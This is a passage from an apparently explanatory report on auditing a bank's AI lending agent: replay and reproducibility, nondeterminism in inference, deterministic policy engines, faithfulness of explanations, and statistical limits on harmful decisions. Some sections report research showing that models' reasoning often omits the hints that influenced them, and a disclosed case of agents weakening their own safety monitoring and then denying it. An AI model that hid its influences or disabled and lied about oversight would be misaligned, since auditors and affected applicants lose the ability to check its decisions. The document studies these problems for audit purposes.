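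Rules about who may change a score can prevent the crudest manipulation. In KYA, a customer can make the risk weights stricter than the defaults but not looser, although an administrator of the whole platform can lower the defaults. Such rules don't stop an agent from avoiding whatever the detector looks for.

Defenders of scores reply that a company can validate its thresholds against later outcomes. The bank could use its post-market monitoring data to compare outcomes, such as missed payments, between periods of high and low scores. If harmful decisions were much more common when the score was below 80, the bank would have evidence for step 3 and a reason to raise its limit from 60. A bank that has done such a study deserves more trust than one that picked 60 because it looked reasonable.

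But the validation can go out of date before it is finished. Missed payments may take a year or more to appear, and by then the bank may have replaced the model. In Jiapeng Li's coding tests, correcting a judge's scores with its error rates on the previous agent version increased the error in comparing the two versions from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. The bank therefore needs fresh human marks for each new version. It should also keep some of the outcome data away from the team that tunes the agent, or the team may start tuning the agent to that data too.

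Repayment data also exists only for people who got a loan, so the bank never learns whether an applicant the agent refused would have repaid. To validate the score for refusals, the bank could ask experienced loan officers to decide a random sample of the refused applications again, without seeing the agent's decision or score.

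## What a reproducible decision shows

Step 2 of the bank's argument is that replayed decisions come out the same, as all 500 did in the audit firm's test. The strength of this evidence depends on which parts of the system the firm reran, because people use "reproducible" to mean at least four things.

### Four kinds of replay

In a rule replay, the auditor recomputes the policy engine's verdict without using the language model. The auditor takes a logged proposal, such as approving a loan of 18,000 euros, applies the rules that were in force at the time, and checks whether the verdict matches the logged one.

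A playback covers the whole run but still doesn't call the model. The harness starts again from the beginning and uses the stored model and tool responses. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes a system that stores each model response under a hash of the full request, including the instructions, the model's name and the tool definitions. In strict mode, the system compares the new events with the old ones and stops at the first difference. In permissive mode, the default, it makes a fresh model call whenever a request has changed, so an auditor should ask which mode the bank used. Nakajima promises only that the system can rebuild a run from its log, and running the agent again could still give a different result.

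An exact rerun means sending the same prompt to the model again and checking whether it produces identical text. Repeated trials mean running the agent many times on the same cases and measuring how similar the results are.

| Kind | What the bank must store | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|
| Rule replay | The proposed action, the facts the rules used, the rule version and the time of the decision | The rules give this verdict on these facts |
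| Playback | Every model and tool response, the request behind each one, and the harness's version | The harness turns these responses into the same actions |
| Exact rerun | The prompt, the exact model, its settings, the tool responses, and the hardware and software versions | The model still produces this text under these conditions |
| Repeated trials | The test cases, the starting state of every system, and a separate record of each attempt | The agent's behaviour varied little in these trials |

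Small omissions can spoil a replay. The bank accepts payslips less than 90 days old, so a rule replay that uses today's date instead of the original will reject payslips that were valid at the time. Reruns need stored tool responses because the credit bureau may return a different score today. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) points out that stored responses may not be enough. If the agent makes a tool call it didn't make the first time, there is no stored response, and the test needs a rule for what to do.

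### Why the same prompt can give different text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest score. The same prompt should therefore always give the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

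The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. The differences inside a language model are usually tiny, but when the top two tokens have almost equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text may then change too.

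*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, showed that the order in which numbers are added varies mainly because of changes in batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. The software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, so the text a bank receives can depend on how many other customers are using the server at that moment. Many engineers had attributed the variation to the many cores in a graphics chip, which finish their work in an unpredictable sequence. But repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip gave exactly the same result every time.

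The company asked a Qwen3 model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City".

That difference is harmless, but how requests are batched can also change what an agent does. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) tested 188 queries that required a model to call a function, and rearranging the batch changed the call in two of them. On one type of chip, the output varied even when the model processed one request at a time. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the load on a server changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 maths problems.

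Developers also change the models on their servers, and the way they route requests, without notice. A bank that runs an agent again on such a model is therefore conducting what Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, calls "a new experiment, not a reproduction". According to *Causal Agent Replay* (2026), some leading models don't accept a temperature setting. A logged temperature can also be wrong, as in some of Khatchadourian's experiments, where the logs recorded zero although the requests had left the setting out.

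This makes the audit firm's perfect result look a little suspicious. If each decision had just a 1% chance of changing when the model ran again, the chance of 500 matches out of 500 would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Either the agent's decisions are more stable than that, or the firm never ran the model again and instead did a rule replay or a playback. Anyone relying on the result should ask the firm whether it ran the model again.

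### What batch-invariant computation fixes

Batch-invariant computation adds the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab used it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, it increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 55, or to 42 with an improved version. *LLM-42* (2026) reported a worse case from January 2026, in which one request that needed reproducible output cut the speed of a batch of eleven by 56%. The paper suggests that the slowdown may be why people mostly used the method for debugging and verification.

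The slowdown from deterministic processing has shrunk a great deal since then. In November 2026, Xin and colleagues reported that Detent took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as ordinary processing, while the deterministic modes built into two popular servers took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long. Detent keeps the fast calculation routines and fixes only how the server chooses between them. BlockLock protects selected requests by fixing the shape of the batch around them, and Qi and colleagues measured less than half the delay of one server's built-in mode. A bank that runs its own model can no longer easily dismiss exact reruns as too slow.

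These guarantees hold only for a fixed setup. A new chip or software version can change the text, so the bank would have to keep the old setup running, or be able to rebuild it, for as long as it wants to rerun old decisions. The method removes only rounding differences, so it doesn't make the model's answers correct.

### The case for deterministic rules

The strongest argument for replay accepts that models vary and asks only that the rules judging their actions do not. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, whose subtitle is *Policies on Paths*, defines each policy as a function:

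πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent's identity, Pᵢ is the list of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes next, and Σ holds relevant facts about the organisation's other agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate policy j. The policy engine then combines all the policies into one score:

vᵢ = 1 − Π (1 − πⱼ)

If two policies each give 0.3, for example, the score is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses it for a person to review, or blocks it.

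The same inputs must give the same score. Otherwise the engine could block an action one day and allow an identical one the next, and nobody could check from the log whether either response was right. If the bank stores the inputs, the score, the response and the policy version at every step, any auditor can recompute the result. This is an advantage over asking a second language model to approve each lending action, because when an applicant complains, the bank can show exactly which rule stopped the loan.

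The paper also argues that deterministic policies and a versioned trail satisfy the AI Act's requirement for a documented and repeatable risk management system. That goes too far, because reproducing a decision shows that the bank applied its rules, but the rules may miss the most important risks, which Article 9 also requires the provider to identify.

Reproducible scores can also be wrong. The formula treats the policies as independent, so if both of the 0.3 scores come from the same outdated payslip, the engine counts one problem twice. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet calibrated such scores against real violations, because people have marked the violations in too few runs.

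VeriWeave Govern, the control software by Mohsenzadegan and colleagues, applies the same idea with three verdicts: allow, review and deny. A prohibition overrides any rule that would allow the action, and an unknown action or missing evidence leads to review by a person. The software always returns the same verdict, reasons and list of matching rules if the request, rule version, evidence processing, threshold and evaluation time are the same. It attaches a hash of the rule set to each response so an auditor can tell which rule set it used.

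Tying each decision to its rule version made verdicts more accurate in tests on synthetic cases. VeriWeave Govern gave the correct verdict 98.9% of the time and never allowed an action it should have stopped. Without the feature that handles rule versions and dates, it was correct 91.6% of the time and wrongly allowed an action in 6.7% of all cases.

Auditors also need to know which version of the rules applied. Suppose the bank shortened its limit for payslips from 90 to 60 days in August. A July approval based on a 75-day-old payslip should pass a historical replay, which applies the July rules. An auditor who applied the current rules instead would report a violation that never happened.

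### How a wrong decision replays perfectly

Replaying a rule does not show whether the rule is good. Replaying the decision on the same customer's second 18,000-euro loan will approve it every time, because the 25,000-euro rule ignores existing loans.

VeriWeave Govern's own evaluation contains a milder example. Two people independently judged 150 constructed cases based on EU and Austrian law and agreed on every one. The software matched them on 120 cases and sent the other 30 to review, although both people would have allowed them. A language model, Gemma 4 31B, matched them on 146. Neither system allowed anything the two people would have stopped, and a bank might well accept some unnecessary reviews in return for rules it can check. But replaying the software's 30 review verdicts would have given the same result every time, without showing that people disagreed with them.

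Replaying a decision also reuses any false input, such as an income the agent misread from a payslip. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues assume that the trusted sources supplying their software have not been compromised, so their proof doesn't cover this problem.

The auditor can start further back by having the agent reread the image of the payslip. That would catch an occasional error but not a consistent one, because, as Khatchadourian writes, "A constant wrong answer has perfect agreement". A document reader that always confuses the same two digits would still produce the same wrong income, so a person has to read some of the payslips too.

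### The same decision by different routes

Even a matching decision can hide a change in behaviour. Khatchadourian (2026), in *DFAH-Bench*, had two models work through 100 synthetic cases three times each. Half the cases were suspicious transactions and half were errors in financial data. For each case, the study calculated the share of the three runs that gave the most common result, and then averaged these shares over the 190 sets of runs with complete records:

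| What the study compared | GPT-5.6 Terra | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1% | 94.2% |
| Names of the tools, in order | 69.4% | 66.9% |
| Names, inputs and results of the tools | 51.5% | 45.0% |

In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and decided to escalate the problem to a person all three times. But it searched the history of earlier fixes with different terms. One search returned nothing, while the other two returned a record of 50 similar cases. Comparing only the decisions, or even the tool names, would not have shown that the model had received different evidence.

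Some differences matter less, such as a reworded reason, which the strictest comparison also counts as a different route. The study did not establish that any of the varied routes led to worse decisions, so an auditor can use a low figure in the bottom row to decide where to look, but not to measure harm.

The results also depend on the number of runs. Suppose an agent approves an application 90% of the time and refuses it the other 10%. The chance that all k runs agree is 0.9ᵏ + 0.1ᵏ, which is 73% for three runs but 43% for eight. A bank could make the same agent look more reproducible by running it fewer times.

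### Why consistency can reward failure

Repeated trials become more useful when someone knows the correct answer to each case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, run an agent several times on each task and count its successes. Their measure of outcome consistency is:

C = (1/T) × Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

T is the number of tasks, and pₜ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded at task t. The formula comes from the variance of a result that is either success or failure, which is p(1 − p). The variance is largest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². With five runs, a task can score as follows:

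| Successful runs | Success rate p | Consistency (2p − 1)² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 of 5 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| 2 of 5 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.6 | 0.04 |
| 4 of 5 | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that fails every time scores 1, the best possible result, while an agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. The failures don't have to be alike. If the correct decision is to approve a loan, an agent that declines it three times and passes the file to a loan officer twice also scores 1, because all five runs failed.

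Rabanser and colleagues deliberately separated consistency from accuracy, and the two figures are informative together. Suppose two loan agents are both right 80% of the time. One is always right on 80 of 100 test applications and always wrong on the other 20, so its consistency is 1. The other is right in four runs out of five on every application, so its consistency is 0.36. If the bank studies the first agent's 20 failures, it might find that they all involve self-employed applicants, and it could then send those applicants' files to loan officers. It can't single out a group like this for the second agent, which could be wrong about any applicant.

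With only a few runs per task, an erratic agent looks better than it is. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but with five runs per task it will score 0.2 on average, because on some tasks it will happen to succeed or fail at least four times. The bank cannot calculate this measure from its 500 replays because nobody checked whether the original decisions were correct.

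### What replay does establish

If the audit firm did a rule replay, its 500 matches are good evidence that the policy engine applied the stated rules to the recorded facts. The replay is a useful test of one control. A mismatch would have meant that the log lacked something the rules needed, the bank had changed the rules without recording it, or the engine had a fault.

Replay can also show how a different input would have affected a decision. VeriWeave Govern produces certificates by recomputing a real verdict with one fact changed. In the published example, the software allows an action, but sends it to review if the supporting evidence is removed and denies it if the action would send secret data outside the organisation. A loan officer could check whether a refused applicant would have passed with a more recent payslip. Before activating new rules, a bank could run old cases through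 them to see which verdicts would change.

These what-if answers are reliable only up to the first verdict that changes. *agent-risk* (2026) sets out the reasoning for replacing one rule with another. While both rules give the same verdicts, the recorded run shows what would have happened. Once they differ, the agent would have received a different response, so the record no longer applies. Replay could identify the first approval in each file that the engine would have blocked if the 60-day limit had applied in July, but it couldn't show whether the agent would then have requested a newer payslip, refused the applicant or passed the file to a loan officer.

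To see what the agent might do after a chosen step, the bank can use what Nakajima calls a fork. The system replays the stored responses up to that step and then lets the agent continue live. The live part is a new trial, so the bank should run the fork several times before drawing conclusions.

### When behaviour may vary

Agents don't always need to take the same route. Khatchadourian notes that several routes may be reasonable for the same case, and Rabanser and colleagues accept that repeating the same steps may be undesirable in open-ended creative work. It makes no difference to an applicant whether the loan agent orders the credit report before or after reading the payslip, or whether two approval letters are worded slightly differently.

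It matters if the agent checks an applicant's existing debts in one run and skips them in another, or if it approves an application on Monday and rejects the same one on Tuesday because the server was busier. Before testing, the bank should decide which steps and results must stay the same and which may vary. It should also test cases in which a relevant fact changes, because an agent that gives the same answer after an applicant loses their job is making a mistake, even though its answers are consistent.

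## Whether an agent's explanation is evidence

A replay can show that the loan agent refuses the same applicant every time, but it can't show why. The bank could offer the auditor explanations to fill that gap. Suppose the agent refuses a woman who wants to borrow 12,000 euros, and the bank's file gives low income as the reason. That explanation could have come from three places:

- The policy engine blocked the approval and logged the rule it had applied.
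- The language model stated a reason, either while working on the file or afterwards.
- An analyst examined the decision later and calculated which inputs had mattered most.

An explanation is faithful if it names what caused the output. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation seems to people. Low income is a plausible reason for almost any refusal, so most readers would accept it even if the agent had refused an applicant because of her nationality.

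A faithful explanation can reveal a bad decision. If an agent refuses a loan because it misread a monthly income of 3,100 euros as 1,300, "low income" is a faithful explanation of the refusal, but the refusal was based on a mistake.

### Who is entitled to an explanation

According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions for use must also describe any technical features that help explain the output, but only "where applicable", so the article doesn't clearly require every system to have such features. Since the bank is both provider and deployer, these requirements benefit its own loan officers.

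Article 86 requires deployers to explain certain decisions to the people affected, and the European Commission's *Article 86* page sets out the conditions. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system in nearly any of the Annex III areas. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation has to cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A refused applicant who suspects discrimination would have a good claim to an explanation. People whose loans the agent approves have little reason to ask for one, so the bank will mostly be explaining refusals.

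Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that Article 86's practical impact may be limited, partly because the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, contains an equivalent right.

Neither article entitles an auditor to an explanation or sets a test for whether an explanation is faithful. But the European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. An applicant can hardly challenge a bank's refusal effectively if the reason it gives her played no part in the decision.

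### Explanations from rules

The policy engine's explanation is the easiest to trust. If the log is accurate, the rule cited in the explanation is the one that blocked the action, and an auditor can confirm this by recomputing the verdict. However, the explanation covers only the engine's verdict. If the model decided to refuse the loan before proposing any approval, no rule blocked anything, so the engine produces no explanation for the refusal.

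A correct rule can still be a poor explanation for a refusal if other rules would have led to the same result. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gives an example from US public housing. A family has more than $100,000 in net assets and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone makes it ineligible. Google's Gemma 4 12B explained the refusal by citing only the assets. The explanation was true, but a family that reduced its assets and applied again would still be refused because of the home.

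Arunkumar V tested 20 models on refusals like this one, most of which had several independent reasons. Of 17,859 explanations that correctly gave at least one complete reason, 37% cited only facts the applicant could change without getting a different decision. The strongest models avoided this problem in 92% to 99% of cases overall, but only 84% on average when there were four or more independent reasons. Asking for every rule that led to the refusal helped the weaker models considerably. A bank that writes its refusal letters with a language model should therefore give the model every rule that applied, taken directly from the policy engine.

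### What models write about their own reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps look like a record of how the model reached its decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimated that 217 of 1,000 recent papers on the technique relied on the chain of thought as such a record for their methods or safety claims.

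To test whether a model's reasoning reveals what influenced its answer, researchers can plant an influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. As Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*, Anthropic did this in its 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's mentioned it 39% of the time. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they used hints more often, but their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

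Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each kind of hint, which always pointed to a wrong answer. If the model switched to that answer, Young counted the hint as an influence, and another model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged relying on it. The reasoning did so in 69.7% of 10,276 cases, ranging from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The kind of hint also mattered:

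| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor favoured this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's hidden data listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The grading software expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had taken this answer from the answer key without permission | 79.4% |

The first two are the most worrying for a bank, because loan files often contain earlier decisions and colleagues' opinions. A note that the branch manager "wouldn't lend to this one" might influence the agent without appearing in the reasons it gives.

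These percentages depend heavily on the method. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost double Anthropic's figure. Young suggests that clearer hints, a different judge and changes to the model may explain the gap. Judging the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7% to 82.6%. So a bank shouldn't quote a published faithfulness rate as if it were a fixed property of its model.

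Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer shown to the user. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. A refusal letter may therefore leave out an influence that the agent's reasoning mentions, so the auditor should ask for the reasoning too, though some developers supply only a summary.

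*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary test questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length generally did better. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 and, when asked how, described carrying digits from one column to the next. Researchers who traced its internal activity found that it had partly used memorised patterns for adding similar numbers. A model's account of its actions can also be wrong. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure that an agent weakened a safety monitoring system and then denied it.

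There is also evidence that a model's stated reasons are informative about its behavior. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) had other models predict how a model would behave on related cases, with and without its explanation. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

### Analyses of which inputs mattered

Input attribution methods give each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. Banks can apply them to ordinary credit-scoring models as well as to AI agents. In 2022, *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* compared six methods on four datasets and found that they often gave conflicting results about which inputs mattered. Practitioners had no principled way to choose between the conflicting results.

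One source of disagreement is the baseline, the case with which a method compares the applicant. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) notes that an input can look relevant with one baseline and irrelevant with another. Suppose a simple scoring model uses this formula:

score = 0.01 × monthly income − 0.02 × monthly debt payments

For a model this simple, each input's contribution is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline. The refused woman earns 2,000 euros a month and pays 500 euros towards debts:

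| Baseline | Contribution of income | Contribution of debts |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (earns 3,000, pays 400) | −10 | −2 |
| Typical refused applicant (earns 2,000, pays 300) | 0 | −4 |

Income is the main reason in the first row and irrelevant in the second. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines for comparison. A bank that wanted to hide the role of income could choose the second baseline without changing its model or reporting a false number.

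Agreement between explanation methods can also be misleading. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) made agreement a training goal, so two methods might agree because the developer trained the model to make them agree.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that many of these disagreements arise because the methods calculate different quantities, and that a disagreement indicates a faulty method only when the baseline and other settings are the same. An auditor should therefore ask the bank to choose its method and baseline before seeing any results, and to justify the choice.

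Many attribution methods need access to a model's internal calculations, which a bank that licenses a language model often doesn't have. Even with that access, the results may not help. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked an AI agent to predict whether a given edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. They gave it three tools that translate a model's internal activity into readable descriptions or lists of concepts, but none improved its predictions. Anyone who can run the model can instead make the edit and see whether the behaviour changes.

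### Changing only the income

A counterfactual test changes the fact an agent gave as its reason and checks whether the decision changes. If low income drove a refusal, a higher income should change the decision. Before running the test, the auditor should check that the stated reason matches the file. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked models to choose between candidates and name what was missing from a rejected candidate's profile. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the profile contained the supposedly missing fact.

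The auditor can then test the loan refusal in four steps:

1. Make a copy of the application in which the woman earns 3,000 euros instead of 2,000. Her bank statements have to match the new payslip, or the agent might refuse the loan because the documents conflict.
2. Make a second copy with a change that shouldn't matter, such as a different phone number for her employer.
3. Give the original and both copies to the agent in fresh sessions. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) warns that the result can be biased if the model still sees its own earlier decision.
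4. Repeat each version many times. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that one run can't settle whether an explanation is faithful, because both decisions and explanations vary between runs.

Suppose the agent refuses the original 28 times out of 30, the higher-income copy 3 times and the copy with a new phone number 27 times. The auditor then has strong evidence that income affected the decision.

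Karvonen and colleagues used the same number of repeats to find out why Gemma 3 27B kept misdescribing a short piece of code. The model gave the wrong range of results in 26 of 30 responses. When they renamed two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. A complete investigation of 5 to 15 such experiments cost about one or two dollars. Loan files are longer than most of those prompts, but a bank could still afford to test hundreds of refusals.

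The irrelevant change in step 2 is essential because any edit can change a model's choice. In one of Rastogi's three experiments, adding a fact the model had said was missing changed its choice more than adding an unrelated sentence did. The other two didn't clearly confirm this. In the strongest result, an unrelated sentence had more effect when added to the profile the model had criticised than to one it hadn't mentioned. Without the irrelevant change as a control, an auditor could mistake such an effect for proof that the model's stated reason was faithful.

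If the agent still refuses the higher-income copy, the stated reason may be false, or there may be a second reason that is enough on its own, as in the housing example. The auditor can distinguish these by changing the debts as well:

| Version of the file | Only income matters | Income or debts alone is enough to refuse | Only debts matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Refused | Refused | Refused |
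| Higher income | Approved | Refused | Refused |
| Lower debts | Refused | Refused | Approved |
| Both changes | Approved | Approved | Approved |

The last two columns look the same for the higher-income copy, so the lower-debts copy is needed to tell them apart. If the agent approves the lower-debts copy, income wasn't the reason, and the bank has given the applicant a false explanation.

An explanation can be accurate and pass the test but still leave out discrimination. Suppose the agent requires 2,500 euros a month from foreign applicants but only 1,800 from citizens. It rejects a foreign applicant who earns 2,000 euros and gives "low income" as the reason. That explanation passes the test because she would get the loan if she earned 3,000 euros, but she would also get it if she were a citizen. An auditor therefore has to change characteristics that no explanation mentions, including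 nationality, sex and age, and details that may stand in for them, such as an address.

The same method works for all three kinds of explanation whenever they include something the auditor can change. The auditor can recompute a rule's verdict exactly, but has to compare rates over repeated runs to test a model's stated reason or an attribution. An explanation such as "She would have needed 2,400 euros a month" can be tested by trying 2,300 and 2,500, while "The application was weak overall" can't be tested because it gives the auditor nothing to change.

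Models can produce specific claims like that themselves, and *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models did so more faithfully. But one style of prompt made the explanations look more like human reasoning and also made them less faithful, so a bank that improves the wording of its explanations should retest them.

A passed test supports only the claim that changing the stated factor changes the decision for this applicant and this version of the agent. It doesn't show that the agent read the income correctly, that the income requirement was sensible, or that the agent treats other applicants the same way. The auditor would have to test a random sample of the quarter's refusals to draw any conclusion about them as a whole.

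### How unfaithful reasoning can still help

Some researchers reply that a model's reasoning can be useful for finding faults even if it isn't fully faithful. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argue that reading this reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour is imperfect but promising. Barez and colleagues also recommend continuing to use it for monitoring, although they don't accept it as sufficient proof of how a model works.

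An auditor can treat a suspicious passage in an agent's reasoning as a lead and test it. Suppose nationality influenced 50 refusals and the agent's reasoning mentioned it in only half of them. Searching the reasoning for mentions of nationality would give the auditor 25 files to test. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the other refusals were fair because their reasoning never mentioned nationality.

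Even flawed reasoning can help an auditor decide what to check. If the agent writes down an income of 1,300 euros and later uses 3,100 without comment, its notes don't explain how it corrected the figure, but the auditor can see from them which payslip to check.

An agent's reasoning may become a less useful source of leads. Korbak and colleagues warn that it could be fragile and ask developers to consider how their decisions affect it. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than expected. A bank that relies on reading its agent's reasoning should therefore repeat a test like Young's after every model update. It could add a note with a branch manager's opinion to some test applications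 and, where the note changes the decision, count how often the reasoning mentions it.

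## How much tested and observed performance is enough

Even if all the bank's records are genuine, the bank still has to justify inferring step 5 (the agent operated safely) from step 4 (the trust score stayed above 60). Safe operation depends on how many of the 20,000 decisions were harmful. To count those, someone has to compare the decisions with ground truth (the correct answer or the real outcome). A log lists the actions the agent took, but not the ones it should have taken.

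### Finding the right answer

Ground truth is easy to get for some parts of the job. A person can check the income the agent recorded against the applicant's payslip. It is much harder to find out whether the applicant could afford the loan.

Repayment is a slow test of a lending decision, because most defaults come long after the quarter ends. It is also an imperfect measure, since a borrower may default on a sensible loan after losing a job or repay an unaffordable one by borrowing from relatives.

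The missing outcomes for refused applicants are a bigger difficulty. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the system's own decisions determine which cases get a correct answer, or label. Suppose the agent approved 11,600 applications, refused 5,000 and passed the other 3,400 to loan officers. Years later, 11,252 of the approved borrowers have repaid and 348 have defaulted. The repayment data can't show whether the agent was right in 68% of its 16,600 decisions, as it would be if everyone it refused would have repaid, or in 98%, as it would be if they would all have defaulted.

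The bank has three ways to learn about refused applicants, and each has a drawback:

- It can lend to a small random share of them, which costs money and may leave some of them with debts they can't pay.
- It can ask a credit bureau whether they borrowed elsewhere and repaid, but other lenders chose those borrowers too.
- It can use the blind review by loan officers described earlier, which takes weeks instead of years, but the officers can be wrong.

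The most practical plan is probably to use the officers' judgements now and check them against repayments later.

A benchmark's prepared answers can also be wrong. Rabanser and colleagues tested agents on only 26 of the 50 airline customer service tasks in the benchmark τ-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24, such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. Excluding those tasks significantly raised the agents' measured accuracy, although the agents had not changed.

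### What a clean sample proves

Suppose experienced officers now judge the audit firm's 500 files from the original documents and find no harmful errors. Some of the other decisions could still be harmful, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on the harmful share of all decisions.

Let p be the share of decisions that are harmful. A randomly chosen decision is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the chance that n of them are all harmless is:

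(1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

For 500 files, the limit is 3/500, or 0.6%, so up to 120 of the 20,000 decisions in a quarter could be harmful. To lower that number to 20, the officers would have to check almost 3,000 files without finding a harmful error.

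The 95% means that if the true rate were above 0.6%, a sample this clean would turn up at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.6%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand.

Suppose that 20 of the 20,000 decisions each harmed someone. Any one of those decisions had a 97.5% chance of being left out of the sample, so the officers had about a 60% chance (0.975²⁰) of missing all 20 and reporting a perfect result.

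Finding an error raises the limit:

| Harmful errors among 500 files | Best estimate for the quarter | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 1 | 40 | 190 |
| 2 | 80 | 250 |
| 3 | 120 | 310 |

The bank's actual evidence is much weaker than the evidence in the first row. The audit firm's replays didn't check any decision against the right answer, so n is zero and the replays give no upper bound on the rate of harmful decisions.

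As in the earlier example, the officers would find more problems by starting with the 216 files that lowered the trust score. But if they have time for only 500 files, they can pick only 284 at random from the 19,784 that the detector didn't flag. Even if they found no harmful decisions in those 284, there could still be up to about 210 among the unflagged files.

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Xingyu Zhao, 2026) distinguishes debug testing from acceptance testing. Debug testing looks for faults to fix, so it favours difficult cases. Acceptance testing estimates how often the system will fail in real use, so its cases have to resemble that use. One set of tests can serve both purposes if the tester corrects the estimated failure rate for the extra difficult cases.

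The number of faults found and fixed is also poor evidence of reliability. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

### What the 3/n limit assumes

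For a claim about the past quarter, the auditor mainly needs to pick files at random from a complete list. Each file then has the same chance of selection, so it doesn't matter if all the harmful decisions happened on one Saturday. If the log is missing entries, the limit covers only the decisions in the log.

The officers must also recognise the harmful decisions they review. If they catch only 80% of them, the limit rises from 0.6% to 0.75%, or 150 decisions in the quarter. The bank can measure this catch rate by planting errors, as it can for the officers' approvals.

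A claim about the next quarter needs more assumptions. Zhao explains that the simple calculation assumes the cases are independent and drawn from the same pattern of use, and that the system doesn't change. Cases are often not independent. For example, a broken link to the credit bureau could spoil 300 decisions in one afternoon, and a quarter without such a failure provides little evidence about how often they happen. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) studies what an assessor can conclude when tests may not be independent.

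### Failures too rare to test for

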